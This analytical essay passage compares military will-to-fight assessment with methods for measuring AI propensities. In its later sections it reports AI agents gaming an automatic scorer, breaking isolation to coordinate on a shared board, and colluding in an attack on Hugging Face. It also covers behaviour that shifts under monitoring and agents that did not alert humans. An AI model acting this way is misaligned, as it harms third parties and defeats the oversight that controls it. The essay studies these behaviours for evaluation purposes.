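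Surrender depends on opportunity as well as will. Surrounded men can't retreat, so they may surrender when equally determined men elsewhere would have withdrawn. Surrenders can also distort casualty figures. The Philippine Division, an American unit, lost 100 per cent of its men in one day in April 1942 because it surrendered at Bataan. An analyst who used that figure to study how many losses make a unit give up would be treating a result of surrender as its cause.

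### The 18th Division

A record of conduct may also contradict earlier judgements of the same unit. In 1968 General Creighton Abrams, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, called the performance of South Vietnam's 18th Division "miserable". Two years later his deputy called it mediocre and second rate. But in 1975 the division held off a force three times its size near Xuan Loc.

The division may have changed over seven years of war. Le Minh Dao, who commanded it at Xuan Loc, took over in 1972, after both ratings. If it did change, the generals' ratings may have been accurate when they made them but out of date by 1975.

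Alternatively, the situation may have changed while the division's disposition stayed much the same. In 1968 the Americans were doing much of the heaviest fighting, and a South Vietnamese unit that held back could expect someone else to step in. By 1975 the Americans had left and the state was about to fall. Soldiers with the same disposition might well have avoided risk in 1968 and fought hard in 1975.

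The generals may instead have been wrong from the start, and Connable favours something close to this view. He writes that senior Americans had a great deal of raw data but little structured analysis, so they judged largely by intuition and too often generalised from personal observations to the whole South Vietnamese army. He thinks a more structured assessment might have changed their estimates. The case can't show whether it would have, because nobody made such an assessment of the division for comparison.

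One battle is not enough to choose between these explanations. An analyst would need to know how the division had fought in 1968 when it had to defend a position alone, and how other observers had rated it at the time. The case is also famous because it was a surprise. If ten divisions had poor ratings and such ratings were right 90% of the time, an analyst would expect one of the divisions to fight well.

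### Models in everyday use

A model that does badly in tests but well in deployment raises the same problem. The developer may have updated the model, its users may rarely create the conditions tested, or the tests may have been poor. But AI companies have an advantage over armies because they have written records of much of what their models do.

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They used Claude to remove purely factual exchanges, which left about 308,000, and to label the values it expressed in the rest. They found 3,307 values, with helpfulness, professionalism and clarity among the most common. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

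Unlike Marshall's ratio, these percentages come from a known number of conversations. They still don't measure a disposition directly, because users chose the situations. If twice as many people asked for something harmful next month, resistance would rise even if the model had not changed. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at different kinds of request. For example, Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed history. Another weakness is that Claude helped label its own conversations and may not recognise its own faults.

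The study also found a few clusters of values that Anthropic had not intended, such as dominance and amorality. The researchers think these mostly came from conversations in which users had tricked the model into ignoring its training. A fixed list of test scenarios might not have included those tricks.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against their own judgement. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm, so a company that relied on complaints would have missed many of them.

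Both studies covered chats but not agents, which can do damage when no user is watching. Outsiders can't repeat either study because the conversations are private and Anthropic holds them.

### Incident disclosures as data

Most public evidence about how agents misbehave in practice comes from incidents that companies choose to describe. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. We can't calculate a rate from this count without knowing the number of runs, and 19 cases would be alarming in a thousand runs but much less so in a hundred million. Clark's data on broken battalions likewise can't be used to estimate the chance that a battalion will break.

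The concentration in May and June is equally hard to interpret. The agents of those months may have been worse, but OpenAI may also have been running more of them or checking more carefully. A count also weights one agent's mistake the same as an event like the joint attack of July 2026, which involved hundreds of agents.

Comparisons between companies are worse, because a disclosed incident has to pass through several stages. The agent must misbehave, someone must notice, and the company must decide to publish. Suppose that two companies each run a million tasks:

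| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 20 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 95% |
| Share of those published | 50% | 100% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 10 | 19 |

Company B has a fifth as many incidents but publishes almost twice as many. If the press and regulators punished it for the longer list, it would have a reason to look less carefully or publish less. The Afghan units that feared losing their mentors if they scored well were in a similar position, but the company controls the record as well as the conduct.

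Disclosures are still strong evidence that a model can behave in a certain way. A single confirmed break-in refutes the claim that a model never breaks into real systems, no matter how many runs there were. A detailed account also lets investigators replay the incident and change one condition at a time, as Anthropic did with the security exercises in which Claude attacked real organisations. Without those incidents, Anthropic would not have known which conditions to vary.

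Companies could make the counts much more useful by publishing the number of runs, the share they reviewed and their rule for selecting cases. They could also draw runs at random and examine each one closely, whether or not anyone had complained. Marshall could have done something similar on Makin, where he had the survivors together for four days. If he had asked every man whether he had fired and whether he had seen a target, and kept the answers, historians would have a real ratio for at least one battle.

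## Cohesion and chain reactions in groups

What a soldier does depends partly on what he sees the others do or expects them to do. Even a complete count of who fired on Makin would have missed this influence, because it would have recorded each man separately. To assess a unit, an analyst also needs to know something about the ties between its members.

### Why German soldiers kept fighting

The best-known study of these ties, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz's *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht* (1948), tried to explain why the German army fought so stubbornly to the end of the Second World War. The two sociologists had worked in Allied psychological warfare, and they relied heavily on interrogations and opinion polls of German prisoners. They concluded that the main reason was the infantryman's primary group, the few men in his company with whom he lived and fought. In their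 account, a soldier kept fighting as long as this group gave him companionship, esteem and protection. Once losses, isolation or hunger broke it up, he thought mainly about his own survival. Individual deserters were more often men who had never fitted into their group than men who opposed the regime.

According to *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World* (Fritz, 1996), Shils and Janowitz held that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent". They made exceptions for a hard core of fervent Nazis and for a belief in Hitler's good intentions, which most soldiers kept until late in the war. Their evidence, like the Viet Cong interviews, probably under-represented the most committed men, and prisoners in Allied hands had good reason to play down their politics.

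For thirty years, few scholars challenged the thesis. Fritz recounts that Victor Madej argued in 1978 that it reversed cause and effect, and that German units were cohesive because they were well trained and organised. Elliot Chodoff suggested in 1983 that ideology motivated men before combat and loyalty to the group took over once fighting began.

Bartov's *Hitler's Army* (1991) made the more basic objection that the groups no longer existed. Most of the army spent most of the war on the Eastern Front, where casualties destroyed the groups. Fritz quotes a German corporal who reported that his company took 75 per cent casualties in the autumn of 1941 and had only 20 men left on 26 October. The replacements were too mixed to form groups of the old kind, according to a review of Bartov's book on the history website Not Even Past. Yet the army held together for more than three years after that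 autumn.

Bartov credits ideology and fear. Propaganda had taught soldiers to divide humanity into "us" and "them" and to expect that defeat would be the end of everything. The army executed some 15,000 of its own men. It also let soldiers plunder and shoot civilians, often against orders, and Bartov thinks this outlet made harsh discipline in battle easier to impose. He keeps the idea of a primary group, but his is an imagined group made up of a whole category of people, so a soldier could remain attached to it after everyone he knew in his platoon was dead.

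Fritz supports the case for ideology with soldiers' letters and diaries. Soldiers could be sentenced to death for criticizing the government in a letter, but nobody forced them to praise it, and many did. Fritz adds that besides hating the enemy, soldiers believed in a national community without class divisions. The letters are good evidence that many soldiers held these beliefs, but to show that the beliefs kept them fighting, a historian would have to compare believers with doubters in units that had suffered similar losses.

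Bartov argues by elimination, so his argument depends on there having been no groups left, which may be an overstatement. In an American rifle company in Korea, the basic bond linked two or more "buddies" who shared a dangerous position, and strangers can form a bond like that in days. The disagreement still matters to an assessor judging a division that has lost most of its men and replaced them with strangers. Someone who accepts the primary-group thesis would expect the division to break, while someone who follows Bartov would first ask what the replacements believe and what happens to deserters.

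### Measuring cohesion

Researchers usually measure cohesion with a questionnaire. Soldiers rate how strongly they agree that the members of their platoon care about one another, work well together and trust their leaders, and the researchers average the ratings across the platoon. The average can mislead if a platoon consists of two close cliques that detest each other.

In the 1980s the U.S. Army tried to build cohesion through a programme called COHORT, which kept groups of recruits together instead of moving soldiers around one at a time. The evaluators' questionnaires met the usual statistical standards of reliability and consistently distinguished COHORT units from others. But the evaluators acknowledged that they did not yet know what else the scores could be used for, because the Army lacked reliable "hard" measures of how well units performed in training.

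Research on other groups offers more evidence. Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper combined 49 studies in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (1994) and found that more cohesive groups performed better. The correlation was about 0.25, so cohesion accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in performance. Commitment to the task explained most of the link between cohesion and performance, while liking among members and pride in the group added little.

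A few of those studies measured both cohesion and performance at two points in time. Earlier cohesion correlated at about 0.25 with later performance, while earlier performance correlated at about 0.51 with later cohesion. Success apparently increases cohesion more than cohesion increases success, which fits Madej's view of the German army. A platoon that wins a field exercise will probably score higher on the cohesion questionnaire afterward. An assessor can still use the score in a forecast, since past success also helps predict performance, but a commander who tries to raise the score through social activities such as bowling may not improve the platoon's performance.

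Later reviews were somewhat more favorable to cohesion. *A Quantitative Integration of the Military Cohesion Literature* (Laurel Oliver and colleagues, 1999) found that cohesion had a correlation of about 0.40 with the performance of military groups and about 0.20 with that of individual soldiers. *Cohesion and Performance in Groups* (Daniel Beal and colleagues, 2003) found that liking, pride and commitment to the task were all related to performance. The link was stronger when researchers measured what group members did than when they measured results, which depend partly on luck and on opponents. Almost none of this research comes from battle, where loyalty carries much greater risks than in a sports team or a training exercise.

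### Friends and tasks

The distinction between liking and commitment became politically important in the United States because opponents of letting openly gay people serve argued that their serving would damage the bonds within units. This argument was much weaker if those bonds did little for performance.

In *Why They Fight*, Leonard Wong and colleagues (2003) defended the older view that close bonds between soldiers keep them fighting. They interviewed American soldiers soon after the invasion of Iraq, and the most common reason the soldiers gave for fighting on was their buddies. Wong and colleagues argued that close ties make a soldier feel responsible for the others and confident that they will protect him. Iraqi prisoners mostly said they had fought because they feared punishment by their own side.

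Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin (2006) replied in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* that performance depends on whether soldiers share a commitment to the group's goals, whatever they feel about one another. They had the better evidence on performance, because the interviews in Iraq did not measure it. All of the Americans had fought in a successful campaign, so their answers could not be compared with those of poor performers, who might have said just as often that they fought for their friends. Soldiers had also described their motives differently in the past. When Stouffer's researchers asked a similar question during the Second World War, 39 per cent of enlisted men mentioned getting the war over with and only 14 per cent mentioned solidarity with the group.

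MacCoun and colleagues, however, relied largely on studies of people who were in no danger. Wong's soldiers were describing why they stayed in a firefight, which may have little to do with how a group scores in a training exercise. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. A soldier who trusts a comrade to protect him relies on that comrade's competence and sense of duty as well as his affection, so a questionnaire could classify this trust as either task or social cohesion.

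Neither kind guarantees that a group will do what its commanders want. In the spring of 1917, soldiers in many French divisions refused to make further attacks, though most continued to hold their trenches. In October 2004, 18 American reservists in Iraq together refused to drive a fuel convoy they considered too dangerous. Either refusal would have been harder for a soldier acting alone. The buddies in Korea shared norms that were mainly about limiting risk, so a man could be loyal to his friends by doing less. Cohesion may therefore make a group's members behave more alike without determining what they do. An assessor needs to know what a unit's members expect of one another before counting a high cohesion score in its favour.

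### A hundred soldiers

Group members can also behave alike without strong bonds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this happens when each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to many choices between two actions. It fits desertion well, because a soldier who leaves alone is easier to catch and punish than one who leaves with a crowd.

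A soldier's threshold is the number of comrades he must see leave before he leaves too. Suppose a company of 100 men has one man at each threshold from 0 to 99. The man with threshold 0 deserts first. The man with threshold 1 sees him go and follows, then the man with threshold 2 follows them, and so on until the whole company has gone. If the man with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first man would desert, because everyone else would need to see at least two men leave.

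| | Original company | Altered company |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| Average threshold | 49.50 | 49.51 |
| Deserters | 100 | 1 |

An analyst who surveyed both companies beforehand would find them practically identical. After seeing how each company behaved, the same analyst would probably describe one as a rabble and the other as loyal troops with one troublemaker. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

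In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has left by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been reached has already left.

The sudden jump also occurs when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of running evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the spread. When the thresholds are tightly bunched, few people act. As the standard deviation (a measure of spread) rises towards about 12.2, the final number of people acting grows slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

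Chance can have the same effect. If an army has equal numbers of men at every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent and forms companies of 100 at random, about 37 per cent of companies will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no one will desert. Another 14 per cent will have one man with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent, so only he will desert. About half of the companies will therefore lose at most one man while some others dissolve, and differences in leadership would not explain why.

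Granovetter supposes that a person gives friends twice the weight of strangers. Imagine a soldier who will leave once half of his company has gone. If 48 of the 100 men have left and he counts everyone equally, he stays. But if those 48 include 15 of his 20 friends in the company, the share who have left seems to him to be (15 × 2 + 33) ÷ 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he leaves. If most of his friends had stayed, the same friendships could keep him there.

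Real people don't have exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or too late, with errors averaging about 3 per cent. Each group had 100 people, whose thresholds followed Granovetter's bell curve at the critical spread. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups joined in almost completely and the rest stalled. When people could make errors, every group eventually joined in, because someone always acted early where the chain would have stopped.

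Unpredictable individuals therefore made large groups more predictable. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict even after 100. Large groups could also start a chain reaction without a natural instigator, because someone would sooner or later act by mistake. If armies work like this, a squad's behavior may be close to random, and an assessor will predict a division's more accurately. Macy and Evtushenko tested this only in simulations, and their simulated people could reverse their decisions, which deserters often can't do.

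Thresholds would also be hard to measure. An interviewer could ask soldiers how many comrades would have to leave before they left too, but few would answer honestly, and some might not know. It may be easier to ask how many of their comrades they expect to stay. A drop in that number would be a warning even if each soldier's commitment had not changed.

### The surrenders of 2021

Such expectations were important in the collapse of the Afghan army. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban at Doha to withdraw its forces. The Taliban then began offering deals to isolated outposts, often through village elders. Soldiers who handed over their weapons could go home, sometimes with money. The deals spread from outposts to whole districts and then to cities. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul nine days later.

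The soldiers had other reasons to give up. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, according to SIGAR's 2023 report, and nearly half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the Doha agreement. The foreign contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left in 2021. Some police had gone months without pay, and some outposts ran short of food and ammunition.

These problems made each other worse. An outpost without air support depended more on its neighbours to keep the road open, so when they surrendered, it lost supplies as well as being left isolated. Each deal freed Taliban fighters to move against the next outpost. It also showed soldiers that they could surrender and live, which made holding out for an absent government look more foolish.

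In Granovetter's model, a small loss that affects everyone can set off a mass desertion. Take the altered company, in which only one man deserts, and suppose that a missed payday lowers every threshold above 0 by one, a change that a morale survey might not detect. The thresholds are now 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98. The first desertion leads two more men to desert, those three lead another two, and so on until the whole company has left.

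None of this proves that the Afghan surrenders were a chain reaction. Units across the country lost American support at about the same time, and each might have given up even if it had heard nothing about the others. A researcher could test this by comparing outposts that were equally short of supplies, to see whether those whose neighbours had surrendered gave up sooner than those whose neighbours were still fighting. The pace of the last nine days and the use of earlier deals to negotiate new ones suggest that expectations mattered. The coalition's ratings could not have captured this, because advisers graded each unit separately.

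### Agents that found one another

AI companies also tend to test their agents one at a time, but they may run thousands at once. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

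OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

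The trouble began with faulty tasks. The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and this led many of them to the board. Most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each:

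| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and an agent's stated reasoning may not show what drove it. The agents' behavior suggests that loyalty to the group mattered more than the last row implies. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. One agent reasoned that "we should obey collective".

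Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. They also found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The group could also restrain its members. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

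The rise in participation resembles Granovetter's model. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share soon passed 90 per cent. But the discovery also made the attack more useful to every agent, so many might have joined even if they couldn't see how many others had. The Afghan surrenders are hard to interpret for the same reason.

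Applying the threshold model to these agents is an inference, since Wijk and colleagues do not use it. Copies of one AI model probably have similar thresholds. If 100 agents would each join only once 20 others had, none will start, but if an accident brings in 20, the other 80 will follow. Until then, every agent tested alone would pass.

Large numbers also make such accidents more likely. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an unauthorised message board. A tester who runs the agent on its own 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no boards, but a company that runs 10,000 copies can expect about ten. In July, an agent set up another board about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about the earlier board.

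The incident cannot show how much the group changed the agents' behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a board. The agents were already trying to cheat before they found each other, so the group did not create that inclination, though it probably does account for the scale of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some goals together that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One researcher says OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so some may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions.

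*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian et al., 2025) compared models alone and in groups in a simpler setting. Six models judged moral dilemmas alone and then in discussion groups of two or three. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. The models only gave opinions, but the result shows that a model's answer alone may differ from its answer in a group.

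A group can develop a preference that its members don't have individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Whole populations settled on one name, and some names won much more often than others, even when a model choosing alone showed no preference between them. A small minority that always chose a different name could sometimes get the rest of the population to switch to it. A tester who examined those models one at a time could not have predicted which name would win.

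## Multi-factor models and response curves

Cohesion, pay, air support, leadership and fear of punishment can all affect whether a unit fights. An analyst who studies only one of them may miss the one that matters most in the next battle. RAND's researchers therefore listed many influences and asked analysts to consider them all. Some AI researchers instead propose choosing a few conditions, varying them deliberately and plotting how a system's behaviour changes.

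### RAND's 29 factors

RAND developed its military model for the U.S. Army between 2015 and 2018. As Connable describes it, the model has 29 factors at five levels:

| Level | Factors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 7 | desperation, revenge, ideology, competence |
| Unit | 7 | cohesion, control, leadership, support |
| Organisation | 7 | training, doctrine, *esprit de corps* |
| State | 5 | strategy, civil-military relations |
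| Society | 3 | identity, corruption and trust |

Analysts can apply the list to anything from a squad to a whole army, using its 61 subfactors to decide what evidence to collect. To assess the factor "unit control", for example, they look for coercion, persuasion and discipline, so they would have to record whether soldiers stay in the line out of conviction or because they fear a flogging.

RAND also rates each factor's durability, meaning how slowly it is likely to change during a single battle. A state's culture changes slowly, so analysts can review it occasionally. Food supply, ammunition supply and medical evacuation can fail in an afternoon, so they need frequent checks. Monthly reports, like those advisers wrote on Afghan units, would be adequate for tracking doctrine but far too infrequent for tracking ammunition.

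A general assessment covers a unit's disposition across a range of circumstances. For a particular battle or campaign, analysts add nine more factors: weather, terrain, fatigue, the mission, allies, and the enemy's reputation, performance, equipment and messaging. Most of these describe the unit's situation, so they are the closest thing in the model to the conditions that define a disposition.

Analysts score each factor from 1 to 20, with higher scores for a more positive influence on the disposition to fight. Beside each score they record their evidence and its source, an explanation, any advice on influencing the factor, and what they still need to find out. In Connable's invented example, a force scores high on training but low on control and leadership. A staff officer could quickly see from the chart that messages or attacks aimed at the leadership are more likely to work than ones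 aimed at the training.

Connable writes that the model can explain a force's will to fight but "cannot quantitatively measure" it. He expects analysts to state their findings mainly in words, and the scores make the chart readable. But he calls 1 to 20 a ratio scale, which normally means that a 20 stands for twice as much of something as a 10, and nothing in the procedure establishes that. Opposite faults can also get the same score, because a score records a factor's influence and not its amount. A 4 for control could mean that officers let the men do as they please, or that officers have shot so many men that the rest are planning to desert.

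Readers of a chart of 29 scores are also tempted to average them, which can hide a serious failure in one factor. Suppose a battalion scores 14 on everything and then runs out of food and ammunition, so its score for support falls to 1. The average drops only from 14 to about 13.6, although the battalion may be close to surrender. Connable doesn't tell analysts to average the scores.

*National Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues) proposes a shorter list of 15 variables for governments. The full study (RAND, 2018) divides them into seven factors, four contexts and four mechanisms. The factors are the stakes, cohesion, popular support, allies, civil-military relations, economic leverage and military capabilities. The contexts, which guide how an analyst interprets the factors, are the type of government, national identity, economic resilience and the length of the conflict. The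 mechanisms are engagement, indoctrination and messaging, economic pressure, and casualties.

Some factors appear in both models but work differently in each. Connable suggests that the loss of trust between President Lyndon Johnson and his generals may have added a little to an American soldier's unease in 1968, while it affected Johnson's decisions directly.

### Simulated soldiers who flee

Armies also try out battles in computer simulations, where the soldiers are usually fearless. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) cites a real soldier's joke about how fearless the simulated men were in one Army program. The RAND team wanted to know what would happen if simulated soldiers could be afraid.

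For this, they borrowed the general ideas of a psychological model instead of using the 29 factors. Steven Silver had written the model in the 1990s for *Close Combat*, a commercial computer game. Each soldier in it has traits such as aggressiveness and intelligence. He becomes afraid when someone shoots at him or hits his friends, and how he reacts depends on his traits and experience.

The team hypothesised that rules like these would always change the soldiers' behaviour and the results of the battle to some degree, and in 7,840 runs they always did. In one series of face-to-face battles, at least a tenth of the soldiers fled every time, and the odds of victory changed in every case. Hodges and colleagues estimate that leaving out fear distorts results by at least 10 per cent, and by about 60 per cent in a few cases.

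The hypothesis could hardly have failed, because any rule that makes some simulated men run will change the outcome, whether or not real men run for that reason. In Frederick Lanchester's equations for aimed fire, each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the sides are equally skilled, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant, so two forces of 100 wipe each other out. If ten men on one side flee at the start, the other side wins with √(100² − 90²), or about 44, men left.

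The runs are still a useful warning to generals that results from simulations of fearless soldiers depend heavily on a false assumption. But they provide no evidence that Silver's rules are correct, let alone that RAND chose the right 29 factors. The summary of the 2018 study by Connable and colleagues is easy to misread on this point because it reports that adding "will-to-fight factors" always changed the outcome.

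Hodges and colleagues call a figure such as "14.2 will to fight" an analytic proxy and want users to understand it that way. They also describe a tabletop game that RAND used to refine its own model before coding it. The game covers battles between the Iraqi army and the Islamic State in Mosul in 2014, when the army abandoned the city, and in 2016–17, when it fought its way back in. Those two battles could provide a harder test than the computer runs did. If the game produced a collapse in the first battle and a long fight in the second, that would support the model, provided the designers had fixed the scores and rules in advance, but it would be very little evidence if they had adjusted the rules to get those results.

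### Explaining any result

Hodges and colleagues describe a trade-off in modelling human behaviour. A model that includes everything is too complex to run except on a very small scale, but decision-makers don't trust one that leaves out most of human nature. Connable prefers to include more. He calls it "absurd" to reduce a culture to a handful of factors, because the result is precise without being accurate. Connable and colleagues also found single-cause theories of will to fight unreliable. The history of the 40 per cent casualty rule supports them, since Clark had found eleven other influences on when battalions broke.

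Because the model includes everything, it rules out very little. In Connable's account, no factor is necessarily more important than another. Suppose an analyst rates a battalion's leadership high and its supply low. If the battalion keeps fighting, the analyst can credit its leaders, and if it stops fighting, he can blame poor supply. Either explanation may be true, but a commander could not have used the ratings to predict which result to expect.

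Giving each factor a fixed weight would help only if analysts had many battles to learn from. Suppose they multiply each of the 29 scores by a weight, add the results, and predict that a unit will hold if the total exceeds some cut-off. With 30 battles, they could almost always find weights that sort every unit correctly, even if a coin toss had decided each outcome. With 60 battles, they could still do so for about half of all possible patterns of outcomes. A perfect fit to a few dozen historical battles would therefore not be evidence that the weights were right.

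Connable could reply that he meant the list as a checklist, not a formula. Analysts are supposed to consider every factor, decide which ones matter in the case at hand, and write down why, so that a reader can dispute the reasoning. Used this way, the list would have improved on the forms that advisers filled in on Afghan units, which had no category for willingness to fight. An adviser who had to write a paragraph on unit support would at least have been more likely to ask what would happen when the support ended.

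Connable also hopes that structure will make written judgements more persuasive. CIA analysts correctly judged the determination of North Vietnam's leaders from 1954 to 1974, yet American policymakers kept believing they could break it. Connable suspects that the analysts failed to persuade them partly because they showed no structured method. He may be right, but the analysts reached the correct judgement without a 29-factor model, so the case is more relevant to convincing readers than to making accurate judgements.

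Connable writes in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2026) that a reliable general model of human will is "highly unlikely" ever to exist. He treats existing methods, including RAND's 2026 how-to guide for tactical assessments, as ways of reducing uncertainty. This aim is modest and sensible, but analysts can show that a method has reduced uncertainty only if they record their expectations before the battle.

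### Response curves

Voudouris and colleagues want testers to commit much earlier. They write the quantity to be measured as *p*(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the conditions π and the system's properties θ. The tester holds the system fixed, varies the conditions, and records how the probability changes. The measurement is the resulting curve, or surface if several conditions vary.

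They divide the work into four steps, which they illustrate with arithmetic. The tester first specifies exactly which system is under test, and second proposes what makes a sum hard, perhaps the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Third, the tester turns each of these into a variable that anyone can measure by looking at the sum. Finally, the tester gives the system many sums at each combination of values, fits a curve to the results, and might then report the highest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

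The third step has to come before any testing, so that "hard" does not just mean whatever systems fail at. The number of steps in a sum does not depend on which systems have failed it, so the tester can use that number to predict performance on sums that no system has seen.

Their second example is the test of honesty under pressure, which varies the user's appeals and the signs of oversight. Voudouris and colleagues call both examples toy illustrations. They tested no system, so there are no results to report. Invented figures can show what results might look like. Suppose a model's log-odds of misbehaving are −5, plus 1.2 for each level of pressure, plus 1.5 if nothing suggests monitoring:

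| Level of pressure | Signs of monitoring | No signs of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 52% |

A company could use this table to decide where the model may work. It could also estimate what happens at a fourth level of pressure that would be wrong to stage. The formula gives 79 per cent without monitoring, but this assumes that each extra level adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the model has a limit it never crosses, the percentage would level off instead, and tests at lower levels might not reveal that limit. The levels also need justification, because nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 0 to 1.

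With 200 runs in each of the eight cells, the tester needs 1,600 runs, and the margin of error in each cell is about 7 percentage points around a rate of 50 per cent. The number of cells grows quickly as the tester adds conditions. If a tester gave each of RAND's 29 factors just two values, there would be 536,870,912 combinations. Testers therefore have to leave out most conditions, and a precise curve can still mislead if they leave out one that matters. Before the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic had never varied the mixture of real and simulated signs that turned out to matter.

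### The ideal band

The chance of solving an arithmetic problem only falls as the number of steps increases. Many propensities, however, can do harm when they are either too weak or too strong. An infantryman who never fires is useless, and so were the men on Makin who shot at trees all night. Daniel Romero-Alvarado and colleagues designed a curve for such cases in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

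In their example, an AI system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very reckless system would try for the $500, and even a slightly timid one would take the $10. On a scale of risk aversion where 0 is neutral, the system is likely to choose well if its propensity lies between −3 and 1, which is the question's ideal band.

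Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper limits of the band, *r* half its width, θ the system's propensity and *a* the steepness of the curve. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of success is then

*P* = σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)) ÷ σ(*a*′*r*)², where *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1.

The first term falls towards zero as the propensity drops below the band, and the second does so as the propensity rises above it. The division raises the peak to exactly 1. For a band from −2 to 2 and a steepness of 1, *r* is 2 and *a*′ is about 1.65. At a propensity of 2, the formula gives 0.999 × 0.5 ÷ 0.930, or about 0.54.

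| Propensity | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.04 |

The curve is symmetrical, so propensities of −2 and −3 also give 0.54 and 0.17. Without the corrections, a perfectly neutral system would succeed only 78 per cent of the time on this question, and 39 per cent on one with a band from −0.5 to 0.5. Another of the paper's examples shows why that would be wrong. A system must choose whichever of two pots, one red and one blue, holds more money. If the red pot holds $100, even a slight liking for red leads to a mistake when the blue one holds $101, but only a strong liking does when it holds $200. The $101 question has the narrower band, but a system with no favourite colour gets both questions right every time.

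To estimate a system's propensity, the researchers give it many questions with different bands and find the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Removing one limit of the band turns the formula into item response theory's ordinary curve for ability. The researchers set the bands from written descriptions of each level, without looking at which systems fail, which avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues object to.

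### Twelve models and four propensities

The researchers tried the method on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each, and kept them easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers. They tested ten models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered with no system prompt and with seven different ones, which ranged from an "absolute and unconditional" preference in one direction to the same in the other.

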